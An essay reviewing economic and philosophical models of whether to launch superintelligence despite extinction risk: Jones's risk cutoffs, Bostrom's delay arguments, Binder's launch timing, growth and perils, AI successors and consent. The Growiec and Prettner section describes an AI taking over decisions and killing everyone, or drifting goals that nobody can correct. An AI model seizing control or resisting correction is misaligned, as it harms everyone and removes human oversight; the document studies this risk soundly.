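Jones first imagines an AI that people can run for as long as they like. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and has a probability δ of killing everyone. When people switch it off, growth stops and consumption stays at its new level. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, so people only choose how many years' worth to take.

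The decision depends on the value of a year of life. A typical American estimate puts the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. Jones calls this ratio v. One more year of AI brings extra consumption of g and a chance δ of losing something worth v, so it pays to continue until

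v = g / δ

The size of the population and the discount rate both cancel out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

With growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent a year, g/δ is 10. People should therefore run the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years' consumption instead of six. How rich that is depends on gamma, which here measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. (The gamma of 0.26 in Bostrom's model applied to extra years of life.)

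If gamma is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when ln(c) is 4 and consumption is 55 times today's level. At 10 per cent growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. So in the model, it is optimal to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards. For comparison, income per head in the United States has risen about 18-fold since 1870.

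If gamma is 2, each doubling of consumption adds only half as much welfare as the one before. The value of a year of life becomes 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of its starting level, and this value reaches 10 when consumption has risen by just 57 per cent. People should then run the AI for 4.5 years and accept a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If gamma is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years and accept a risk of about 2 per cent.

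At a risk of 2 per cent a year, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never switch the AI on, even if their utility is logarithmic. In the model, one extra percentage point of yearly risk reduces the best length of use from 40 years to none, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely.

Logarithmic utility also implies, oddly, that people accept a greater total risk when AI is safer, because they run it for so much longer. At a risk of 0.5 per cent a year, they would run it for 140 years and face a 50 per cent chance of extinction. With gamma at 2, the total risk they accept never exceeds about 5.4 per cent, whatever the growth rate and the yearly risk.

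### A ceiling on what wealth can buy

Jones's second model is closer to the choice Bostrom describes. People either launch the AI or never do, and a launch carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years. The planner discounts the future by 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births. Adding the death rate gives an effective discount rate of 2 per cent.

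With gamma at 2, a person's welfare in any year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption. The average American today has a c of 1 and so a welfare of 6. A billionaire gets almost 7, the upper limit, and economists call utility with such a limit bounded. The average American therefore already has six sevenths of the welfare that money could provide. In a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones illustrated the point by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television.

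Welfare at its ceiling of 7 a year for ever, discounted at 2 per cent, is worth 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, people start one unit below the ceiling, and ordinary growth closes the gap at 2 per cent a year. The discounted value of that shortfall is 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 25, which leaves 325. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent, the shortfall is only 8.3, which leaves 341.7. The risk cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent.

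Now suppose that the AI made everyone infinitely rich on the first day. They would miss nothing, so the future would be worth the full 350, and the cutoff would be 1 − 325/350, or 7.1 per cent. Jones has a general formula for this case:

cutoff = 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1 / (1 + (γ − 1)g₀ / r)

Here g₀ is ordinary growth and r is the effective discount rate. When γ (gamma) is 2, the first fraction is 1/7, the share of possible welfare that people still lack. The second is 1/2, because ordinary growth would supply half of the missing welfare anyway. Multiplying them gives a cutoff of 1/14, or 7.1 per cent, as before. When gamma is 3, the fractions are 1/13 and 1/3, and the cutoff is 2.6 per cent.

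The table gives Jones's cutoffs, with an added row for a gamma of 1.5 calculated from his equations.

| Gamma | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% | 38% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If gamma is exactly 1, utility has no upper limit, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that economists usually assume a gamma above 1. But no economy can deliver infinite consumption, so a strange result in that case is little guide to how people should value a tenfold or fiftyfold gain.

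### Why longer life changes the answer

The last two columns of the table add a medical benefit. If AI also halved the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, life expectancy would double to 200 years. With gamma at 2, the cutoff for fast growth would then rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent. Most of that rise comes from the lower death rate, since the same equations would give a cutoff of 26 per cent if AI halved the death rate and left growth at 2 per cent. A life expectancy of 200 would therefore justify more than three times as much risk as infinite wealth.

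Jones explains that deaths from disease and deaths from AI are "in the same units". Someone who dies of cancer and someone killed by AI both lose their remaining years, and in his model only the total chance of dying matters. Extra consumption, by contrast, adds less and less utility as consumption rises.

This contrast comes partly from the model's assumptions. The value of extra consumption falls quickly as consumption grows, while an extra year of life at 190 adds as much welfare as one at 40, apart from the discount for time. Bostrom's calculations suggest that mildly reducing the value of later years makes little difference. But someone who thought life past 100 added nothing would count only the consumption gains, which give a cutoff near 5 per cent.

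A planner who cares more about the future should accept less risk for wealth alone, but may accept more if AI also reduces mortality. Suppose the effective discount rate without AI falls from 2 per cent to 0.55 per cent. If AI brings infinite consumption but no medical progress, the risk cutoff drops from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to 91 per cent, because lower mortality reduces the effective discount rate from 0.55 to 0.05 per cent and so makes the future about eleven times as valuable.

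The 91 per cent cutoff depends on an assumption about births. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever, and most of the added value comes from people who would not otherwise exist. He acknowledges the concern and offers another example, in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. He concludes that the constant birth rate is unimportant, yet the cutoff in this example is 50 per cent. That is still enormous, but a planner facing a 70 per cent risk would launch only if the birth rate were constant.

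### How well anyone knows gamma

The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts the measured value of gamma at about 1.5 and cites this as support for Jones's assumption that gamma is above 1. Using 1.5 also doubles Jones's main result, raising the cutoff for fast growth to 10 per cent, the same as the median probability of extinction or disempowerment in the latest AI Impacts survey. Judged on wealth alone, a launch would be roughly a toss-up at the median respondent's estimate of the risk, but clearly wrong if gamma were 2.

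Measurements of gamma come from people whose incomes vary within an ordinary range, so they provide little evidence about life at 50 times today's consumption and no direct evidence about whether welfare has a ceiling. In a footnote, Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* credits the economist Philip Trammell with a related doubt. Someone with unlimited money today can buy medicines and machines that no amount of money could buy a thousand years ago, so the ceiling may rise as people invent new things. This is awkward for Jones, because his own account of growth starts from new ideas. If AI created goods that nobody can yet imagine, a utility function fitted to today's goods would understate their value. Still, many of the most valuable inventions would probably be medical, and Jones counts part of that benefit separately.

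### One planner for everybody

Jones's planner chooses for a population in which everyone has the same consumption and attitude to risk. Real people differ in both, so they would disagree about how long to run the AI. In the simple model, with gamma at 2, growth of 10 per cent and a risk of 1 per cent a year, the average American would run it for 4.5 years. Someone with half the average consumption would run it for more than 11 years, at a total risk of about 11 per cent. Someone with twice the average would never switch it on, because a year of that person's life is already worth 13 times their yearly consumption, above the stopping point of 10.

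Jones also concludes that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich ones. But like Bostrom, he leaves aside how unequally people might share the gains.

The people who decide whether to build advanced AI may also like risk more than most. Growiec and Prettner (2026) share this worry with Jones in *The Economics of p(doom)*, and point to the past business successes of the heads of leading companies. They add that competition may push even reluctant companies to take the risk.

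### Extinction as a sum of deaths

Like Bostrom, Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is one in ten either way. He admits that many people think extinction is worse and that treating it as worse could lower the cutoffs. The reasons for thinking extinction is worse mostly concern the people who would have lived later.

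harsimony tried to build this intuition into the model by making each additional person count for less than the one before. If the first billion people matter more than the eighth, losing everyone is worse than many separate losses of the same total size. Starting from a cutoff of about 30 per cent, the blogger first let AI double population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, which raised the cutoff to 52 per cent. Making the value of population logarithmic brought it down to 36 per cent, and a version with a ceiling on that value brought it down to 8 per cent.

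Neither of the lower figures is reliable. The logarithmic version sets today's population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the present world has no more value than an extinct one. The version with a ceiling depends only on how many people are alive at any time, so once the world is well populated, longer lives for the same people add almost no value. Most people would want a model in which extinction is especially bad but it still matters whether they die at 80 or at 200.

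### A cutoff of one in 100,000

Growiec and Prettner reach a far more cautious conclusion than Jones. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that explosive growth would require this AI to take over the important decisions too, because human managers and politicians would slow everything down. If the AI's goals conflict with human welfare when it takes over, everyone dies. Everyone may also die later if its goals start out good but go wrong and nobody can correct them.

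One economic model compares growth of 30 per cent a year after a takeover with a future in which consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year. The planner's choice depends heavily on gamma, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With gamma at 2 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of only about one in 100,000. With logarithmic utility, where extra consumption loses value more slowly, the planner accepts a risk of 45 per cent.

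The shape of the curve only partly explains a difference of that size. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. Entering annual consumption in dollars and setting the minimum at one dollar a year would produce this figure. With gamma at 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years' consumption, compared with six for Jones. At that value, hardly any risk is worth taking, and greater wealth adds almost nothing.

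Using Jones's value of life in the paper's model raises the cutoff from one in 100,000 to about 8 per cent, which is close to his own results. In the logarithmic case, the same starting consumption makes a year of life worth only about 11 years' consumption, so the two cases differ in the value of life as well as in gamma. The paper is therefore poor evidence that a realistic planner would demand near-perfect safety.

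It does add the timing of extinction, which Jones leaves out. Suppose AI brought 30 per cent growth and then certain extinction at a known date. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept this if extinction were at least 42 years away. With gamma at 2, extinction would have to be at least 379 years away, or about 85 years with Jones's value of life. These periods are short because of the 3 per cent discount rate, which makes a year of life a century from now worth about a twentieth of one today.

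One of the paper's published results can't be right. The paper reports that, with gamma at 2, a launch with a 30 per cent risk of extinction at the takeover and a further 30 per cent risk later is acceptable if the second risk is at least 1,785 years off. But the first risk alone is about 26,000 times the paper's own cutoff for acceptable risk, so postponing the second could never make the launch acceptable.

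### Growth without AI, and the value of waiting

Jones's simple model assumes that all growth stops when people switch the AI off, which overstates the benefit of running it. Houlden's extension lets consumption grow by 2 per cent a year without AI. If growth with AI is 10 per cent a year and the existential risk is 1 per cent a year, a planner with nearly logarithmic utility then runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. A more risk-averse planner, with gamma at 2 or 3, doesn't run it at all. Allowing for growth without AI makes less difference when growth with AI is much faster, at 30 per cent a year.

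Houlden also considers pausing before the AI starts. In one set of calculations, a six-month pause cuts the yearly risk by a twentieth or a tenth. The effect ranges from a loss of about 0.4 per cent of the future's value to a gain of 3.3 per cent, and the pause helps only if utility is close to logarithmic and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger cut. In another set, people choose the length of the pause, and the risk falls by 10 or 20 per cent a year while they wait. According to the original table for this set, pausing was often pointless, but in August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had settled on the best choice among nearby options and missed better ones further away. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed, so the table, which Houlden left in the post, is no guide to when people should wait.

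Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give a reason for delay that doesn't depend on gamma. Their planner is risk-neutral, so an extra dollar is worth the same to rich and poor. A new technology raises growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have adopted it can't stop using it. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the planner starts with the industries where the damage would be smallest and adds others as confidence grows.

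In their example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half the industries using the technology cannot give it up, and the yearly damage is between one and five times what they produce. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8 per cent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

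In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that brings faster growth should be adopted more slowly. The damage it can do grows with its power, so faster growth makes a mistake more harmful. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay matters less. When they instead assume that the damage is smaller than the technology's output, the result reverses and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

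They also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly. A company weighs the profits against its own losses and ignores some of the harm to everyone else. It may even adopt the technology first in the industries where it could do the most social damage, because those aren't always the industries where companies themselves have the most to lose. A tax equal to the ignored damage would solve the problem if governments could estimate that damage for each industry. Otherwise, they could temporarily ban the technology from the riskiest industries.

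The argument fits misinformation or cyberattacks better than superintelligence. The model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, which is reasonable for harms that show up early and on a small scale. But if the danger appears only when someone launches a superintelligence, 40 years without a disaster before any launch would be little evidence of safety. People could still learn something by waiting if weaker systems fail in similar ways or if researchers use the time to study the problem.

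### Paying to lower the risk

The models so far mostly treat the danger as something people can accept or refuse. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes somebody will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. He counts only the interests of people alive today. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent, although he doesn't claim they chose the right amount.

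In his main example, Jones assumes a 1 per cent risk of extinction ten years from now. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that people should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If people also cared about one future generation the size of today's, they should spend 29.5 per cent. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 per cent of GDP a year, but in a third of the simulations it is zero, because the risk is very low or the spending achieves too little.

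These sums look too high for the assumptions behind them. Over ten years, 15.8 per cent of GDP is about $134,000 per American. At $10 million a life, reducing risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. The model appears to count ten years of lost consumption as one. Counting all ten reduces the best amount to spend in the main example to zero, and the same problem affects the average across the simulations.

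Safety spending can still be worthwhile after the correction. If the risk is 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent and everything else is unchanged, the corrected calculation again gives 15.8 per cent of GDP. The case for spending that much therefore depends on the risk being closer to the survey median than to Jones's cautious starting point, or on safety work achieving much more for the money.

Growiec and Prettner's figures are larger still. Even with logarithmic utility, their planner would permanently give up 87.5 per cent of consumption to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. Because consumption in their example grows by 30 per cent a year, this loss would put people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been.

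Much smaller budgets are easier to defend. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. In his talk, Jones said that spending a third of 1 per cent of American GDP, about $100 billion a year, would be easy to justify. That is roughly $300 per American. With each life valued at $10 million, a year of such spending would pay for itself if it lowered each American's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by three in 100,000.

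## The case from future generations

The 2026 case for accepting a high risk counts only people who are already alive. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts everyone who might ever live and comes close to the opposite conclusion. Bostrom argued that if future people matter as much as present ones, even an enormous delay is worth accepting for a slightly better chance that humanity survives.

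### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom starts by estimating how many people the nearby universe could support. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. He takes an estimate that machinery around one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and puts the processing power of a human brain at about 10¹⁷. If computers could run human minds, the supercluster could support

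10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

of them at a time. Assuming that each life lasts about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ potential lives. That is some 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹. For readers who doubt that a computer could host a mind, he repeats the sum with ten billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster then holds 10²³ people, and each second of delay still loses more than ten trillion lives.

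This is a stronger reason to reduce existential risk than to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing people do now is likely to move the date of settlement by more than a few decades, whereas extinction would lose all of that time. Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

He gives the result without the algebra, which is easy to reconstruct. Let T be the number of years for which the resources stay usable, S the chance that humanity survives to use them, and d the delay. A delay that improves the odds by one percentage point is worthwhile when

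(S + 0.01) × (T − d) > S × T

or, after rearranging, when d is less than 0.01T / (S + 0.01). With T at one billion years and survival almost certain, the limit is 10 million years. If survival were only 50 per cent likely, it would be almost 20 million.

The number of people cancels out, because delay and extinction are losses of the same future population. A critic who dismisses 10³⁸ minds as science fiction therefore leaves the trade between speed and safety untouched. It is the billion years that matter. Bostrom says that some discounting of later lives would not change his conclusion, but a constant discount rate changes the price drastically. At 0.1 per cent a year, a percentage point of safety is worth ten years of delay instead of ten million, and at 1 per cent it is worth one year. (A lower discount rate doesn't always favour caution, since it made Jones's planner accept more risk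 when AI also reduced mortality.)

Even without discounting, the argument justifies only a finite delay. Over a billion-year horizon, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than one in a billion. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and researchers remove a tenth of what remains each year, waiting stops being worthwhile after about 160 years. On the same assumptions, Bostrom's model for people alive today gave a delay of eight months.

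He had already noticed the contrast in 2003. He wrote that someone who cares only about existing people must balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk that those people die of old age before the benefits arrive. He thought it unreasonable to give the necessary breakthroughs less than about a 1 per cent chance of coming in time.

### Dangers that build up during a wait

The 160-year figure leaves out the risks of waiting. A war or an engineered disease could destroy humanity in the meantime, and a superintelligence might have prevented it. In 2021, Binder published a simple model of this problem in which the only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a permanently safe future. Each year of waiting carries a risk h of extinction from other causes. A launch at time t succeeds with probability a(t), which rises as safety research advances. Success ends all other dangers,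 and failure kills everyone.

If h is constant, the chance of reaching safety by launching at time t is

e^(−ht) × a(t)

where the first part is the chance of surviving the wait. The best moment to launch comes when

a′(t) / a(t) = h

Here a′(t) is the yearly gain in the chance of success, so the left side is the proportional gain. If a launch has a 90 per cent chance of success and another year's work would raise that to 90.9 per cent, the proportional gain is 1 per cent. The extra year is worthwhile if the background risk is below 1 per cent.

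When the launch risk falls at a steady rate r, waiting stops paying once it reaches

p* = h / (h + r)

This is the launch threshold from Bostrom's timing model, except that it uses the death rate of civilisations instead of people and assumes no danger remains after a successful launch. The two models lead to such different advice mainly because people die at a much higher rate than civilisations.

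In Binder's own example, the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year and safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining launch risk each year. The threshold is then 0.94 per cent, which takes 29 years to reach from a starting risk of 20 per cent. Humanity has a 97 per cent chance of surviving those years and then a 99 per cent chance of a successful launch, so its overall chance of success is about 96 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for launching today. A thirtieth year would remove roughly a tenth of a percentage point of launch risk and add the same amount of background risk.

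The table applies the formula to other cases, always from a starting risk of 20 per cent.

| Background risk per year | Safety work removes 10% a year | Safety work removes 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | launch at 0.09%, after 51 years | launch at 1%, after 300 years |
| 0.1% | launch at 0.9%, after 29 years | launch at 9%, after 79 years |
| 1% | launch at 8.7%, after 8 years | launch now |

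Never launching is the worst choice in this model, because a constant yearly risk makes extinction certain in the end. A wait is too long if the chance of surviving it is lower than the chance of success today, because even a perfectly safe launch afterwards would leave worse overall odds. With an 80 per cent chance of success now and a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, no wait longer than 223 years can be worthwhile.

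The size of the background risk is therefore crucial, and estimates of it vary widely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a risk per century of 1 in 10,000 for all natural dangers and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Those add up to about 0.001 per cent a year, a hundredth of Binder's figure, and would lengthen his 29 years to more than 70. At that level of risk, rushing to build superintelligence as a defence against asteroids or nuclear war makes no sense. But these estimates leave out engineered pandemics, which may well be the larger danger.

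Binder also assumes that a successful superintelligence would remove every other threat. If it only halved them, the threshold in his example would also halve, provided the aim was the longest expected future. More worryingly, he concludes that governments and companies that care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher launch risk, because they are more likely to be destroyed than humanity is. A government that feared a 1 per cent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the risk fell to 8.7 per cent. A new safety technique could therefore backfire if it lowered the risk enough to tempt that government but left it far above the level that is best for everyone.

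On the impersonal view, a permanent halt that confined people to Earth until they died out would itself forfeit most of humanity's future. A ban on superintelligence alone might not do that, because people could perhaps still settle other stars with ordinary machines. Taking a few thousand years longer would hardly matter if one percentage point of existential risk is as bad as ten million years of delay.

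### Whether faster growth shortens the danger

Binder treats the background risk as something people can only endure or escape. In *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) suggested that humanity is living through a "time of perils", with technology powerful enough to destroy it but too little wealth to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but lower it in the long run, because people would get through the dangerous period sooner.

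Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a version that leaves out policy. Every level of technology carries some yearly risk, so the total risk depends on how long people spend at each level. Suppose a dangerous stretch of development carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year. The chance of catastrophe is 9.5 per cent if the stretch takes 100 years, and 4.9 per cent if development goes twice as fast and it takes 50. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is inevitable at any speed. Anyone who hopes for a long future therefore has to assume that the risk will fall, in which case reaching the safe period sooner is better. Sending the world back to 1924 might lower the risk for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

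They expect the risk to fall because people in their model, as in Jones's, care more about safety as they get richer. If gamma is above 1, people eventually give up so much consumption for safety that the yearly risk shrinks towards zero. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed one for pollution.

In a simulation with gamma at 1.5, the yearly existential risk is about 0.1 per cent today and starts to fall in roughly 25 years, and humanity's chance of long-run survival is 65 per cent. A sudden jump equal to ten years of technological progress would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump came from launching a superintelligence, a launch risk of just over 1 per cent would cancel the gain.

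The launch risk is awkward for the theory because it comes from crossing a threshold, not from spending years at a given level of technology. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn in which a few black ones mean disaster. In the discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader pointed out that drawing faster doesn't change how many balls are black. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the effect of speed is ambiguous here. If doubling the pace of invention doubles the yearly danger, the total stays the same, since the danger lasts half as long. If it quadruples the yearly danger, the total doubles. They show that a good policy response can sometimes make faster progress safer even then, but only by assuming that the same safety spending protects against several risky experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases does this, but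 protective equipment has to be bought again for every laboratory. If new inventions are the only source of danger, complete stagnation is the safest path.

Their main result also requires all technologies to speed up together. They give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-run survival drops from positive to zero. A race to build superintelligence could easily resemble this case, with computing power growing much faster than anyone's ability to control the systems being built.

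In the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that the paper treats safety policy as one decision made by the whole world. Rival governments may spend too little on safety however rich they are. Another reader noticed that in one of the paper's graphs, faster growth increased the danger over the first hundred years. If superintelligence arrives within that period, the promised safety may come too late. A defender replied that different assumptions would shorten the graph's timescale to decades, which is true but doesn't show that the risk would fall before superintelligence is launched.

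The theory is more persuasive about science in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the chance that faster science worsens the danger from biology at about 6 per cent. That figure is the product of three estimates: a 25 per cent chance that the more worried experts are right, a 50 per cent chance that research can still affect when the dangerous period begins, and a 50 per cent chance that it can't get humanity through that period sooner. The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* finds that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may be high. This is a good reason not to stop technology altogether, but a much weaker reason to hurry superintelligence, which might kill everyone as soon as it arrives. According to the paper's 2024 version, slowing particular dangerous technologies may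 work better than changing the pace of all of them.

### How bad extinction would be

Almost everyone agrees that killing eight billion people would be an atrocity, but philosophers disagree about whether the end of humanity would be a loss beyond those deaths.

Some think extinction is only as bad as the suffering and early deaths it involves. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who held this position in the 1960s, saw nothing bad in humanity dying out if everyone freely chose not to have children. If he was right, Bostrom and Jones omit nothing that matters when they treat extinction as a sum of individual deaths, and their calculation can leave out the billion-year future.

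Derek Parfit objected by comparing peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. The second war adds only about 80 million deaths to nearly eight billion, so counting deaths alone seems to miss most of what makes it worse. A defender can answer that the last generation would suffer in a special way. Samuel Scheffler argues that people who knew the world was ending would lose interest in much of what gives their lives value. But people would not suffer this loss if an AI killed everyone without warning.

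For Parfit and Bostrom, the lost future is by far the greatest part of the harm of extinction. Henry Sidgwick had gone further in the 19th century, calling even a universal and voluntary refusal to have children the "greatest of conceivable crimes". Others who regret the lost future point to the end of art, science and friendship, to projects that earlier generations left unfinished, or to the disappearance of what may be the only beings in the universe that can tell right from wrong. These losses make extinction worse than the deaths alone would, but they don't grow with the number of possible people, so they can't justify a delay of ten million years.

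David Benatar holds that an empty world would be better than this one, because the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses it. The obvious objection is that most people are glad to be alive and would not give up the good in their lives to avoid the bad. Even Benatar accepts extinction only through voluntary childlessness, so his view does not support risking the lives of people who want to live.

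### The trouble with very large numbers

Population size cancels out when people trade speed against safety, but it matters a great deal when they weigh future people against present ones. If one century of settlement could contain 10³⁸ lives, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁸ would save ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people now alive. But nobody can estimate a probability to 28 decimal places, so someone who wanted to hurry could claim a tiny reduction in some other risk as easily as someone who wanted to wait, and either could use that claim to justify almost any sacrifice.

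Bostrom responds to doubts about his numbers by saying it matters only that they are huge. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that they are. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he argues that other writers confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all time, ignore background risk and neglect how populations change. For example, a civilisation with room for 10²³ people might not choose to have that many.

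Background risk weakens the argument most. If humanity faces a 20 per cent chance of extinction in every century, for ever, it will survive four more centuries on average. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to five. If the risk were 50 per cent a century, the average would rise from one century to two. The gain is one century however high the risk is, because the later dangers remain. On the 20 per cent assumption, a percentage point of safety would justify a delay of less than five years, rather than ten million.

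Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that pessimism about existential risk tends to weaken the case for reducing it, because if humanity is in constant danger, it has less of a future to protect. Pessimists can avoid this conclusion by arguing that the danger is temporary. It might end with a rich and cautious society like the one Aschenbrenner describes, or with a safe superintelligence. But if it takes a safe superintelligence to end the danger, humanity's long future depends on how well the superintelligence is launched, which is again a reason for patience.

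### Successors that are not human

The future Bostrom describes need not contain human beings. His larger estimate is of minds running on computers, and he defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who give great weight to the far future, use "human" to include any descendants with comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. Under such a definition, if an AI killed everyone and founded a flourishing civilisation, that might not count as extinction.

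Some people find the idea of AI successors hopeful. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, records four speakers who said that AI could carry life from Earth to other worlds. Two suggested that AI-led missions might preserve human knowledge and DNA in space even if humanity on Earth died out.

Accepting AI successors as a substitute can raise the risk cutoff a lot. Suppose the future without superintelligence is worth 90 per cent as much as the future after a safe launch. If a failed launch leaves nothing of value, the cutoff is 10 per cent. If it leaves an AI civilisation worth half as much as the future after a safe launch, the cutoff doubles to 20 per cent. If that civilisation were worth 90 per cent as much, no risk would be too high, since even failure would be as good as not launching.

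It would be reckless to rely on AI successors to make up for human extinction. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes digital minds as "largely hypothetical". Current AI systems have welfare that matters morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet the requirements of those theories in some way that isn't obvious. Future systems may be different, but a failed launch of superintelligence could also fill the galaxy with machines that aren't conscious. Conscious successors might be miserable or care about nothing that people value, since they would come from an AI that had not turned out as its makers intended. Even if they were happy, that would not help the eight billion people the AI had killed.

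## The case that no benefit gives a right to impose the risk

Bostrom, Jones and the writers on future generations disagree about what to count, but they all compare total gains with total losses. Another objection is that even if the gains are greater, nobody is entitled to take the gamble. A few companies would be risking the lives of more than eight billion people, almost none of whom they have asked.

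Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery, but a patient who chooses a dangerous operation risks only her own life. She can question the surgeon, see another one or refuse the operation. A developer who launches superintelligence is more like a surgeon who operates on a whole town because its residents will live longer on average. The campaign group PauseAI asks in *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* whether readers would join a test flight that engineers gave a 14 per cent chance of crashing. The figure is AI researchers' average estimate of the chance that superintelligence leads to "very bad outcomes" such as extinction. The comparison understates the problem, because people can refuse to board a plane but can't opt out of the risk from a launch.

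### When one person may endanger another

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004) lists the expected value of the harm as one of several technical meanings of "risk". All the risk cutoffs in the previous sections rely on this kind of calculation. In lecture slides for the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Hansson calls it a "myth" that decisions should weigh total risks against total benefits. He thinks this weighing leaves out people's rights, whether they consented, how fairly the risks are distributed, and who is acting with what intentions.

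Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that other considerations can override it. One person may endanger another if the danger is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the endangered person's advantage. Road traffic is a plausible example, because nearly everyone gains from being able to travel and the same rules bind all drivers. A factory that poisons a village to enrich its owners fails the test even if the owners gain more than the villagers lose.

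This can change whether a launch is justified. Suppose success would give 20 more years each to the 80-year-old with 8 years left and the 20-year-old with 60. At a 30 per cent risk of immediate death, the older person's expected remaining life rises from 8 years to 19.6, while the younger one's falls from 60 to 56. Together they gain 7.6 years, so a launch is justified if only the total matters. Under Hansson's test, the 20-year-old can object, because nobody may make her prospects worse just to improve somebody else's.

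T. M. Scanlon's contractualism has a similar effect. He holds that people should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and he compares individuals' complaints one at a time instead of adding them together. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a gamble by each person's prospects beforehand or by how it turns out. Those who take the first view could approve a launch that improved everyone's prospects. Those who take the second have to justify the launch to someone killed at 20 when it fails. She has a stronger complaint than someone who dies at 85 for lack of a treatment, unless the centuries that the treatment might have added count in full.

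### What would count as consent

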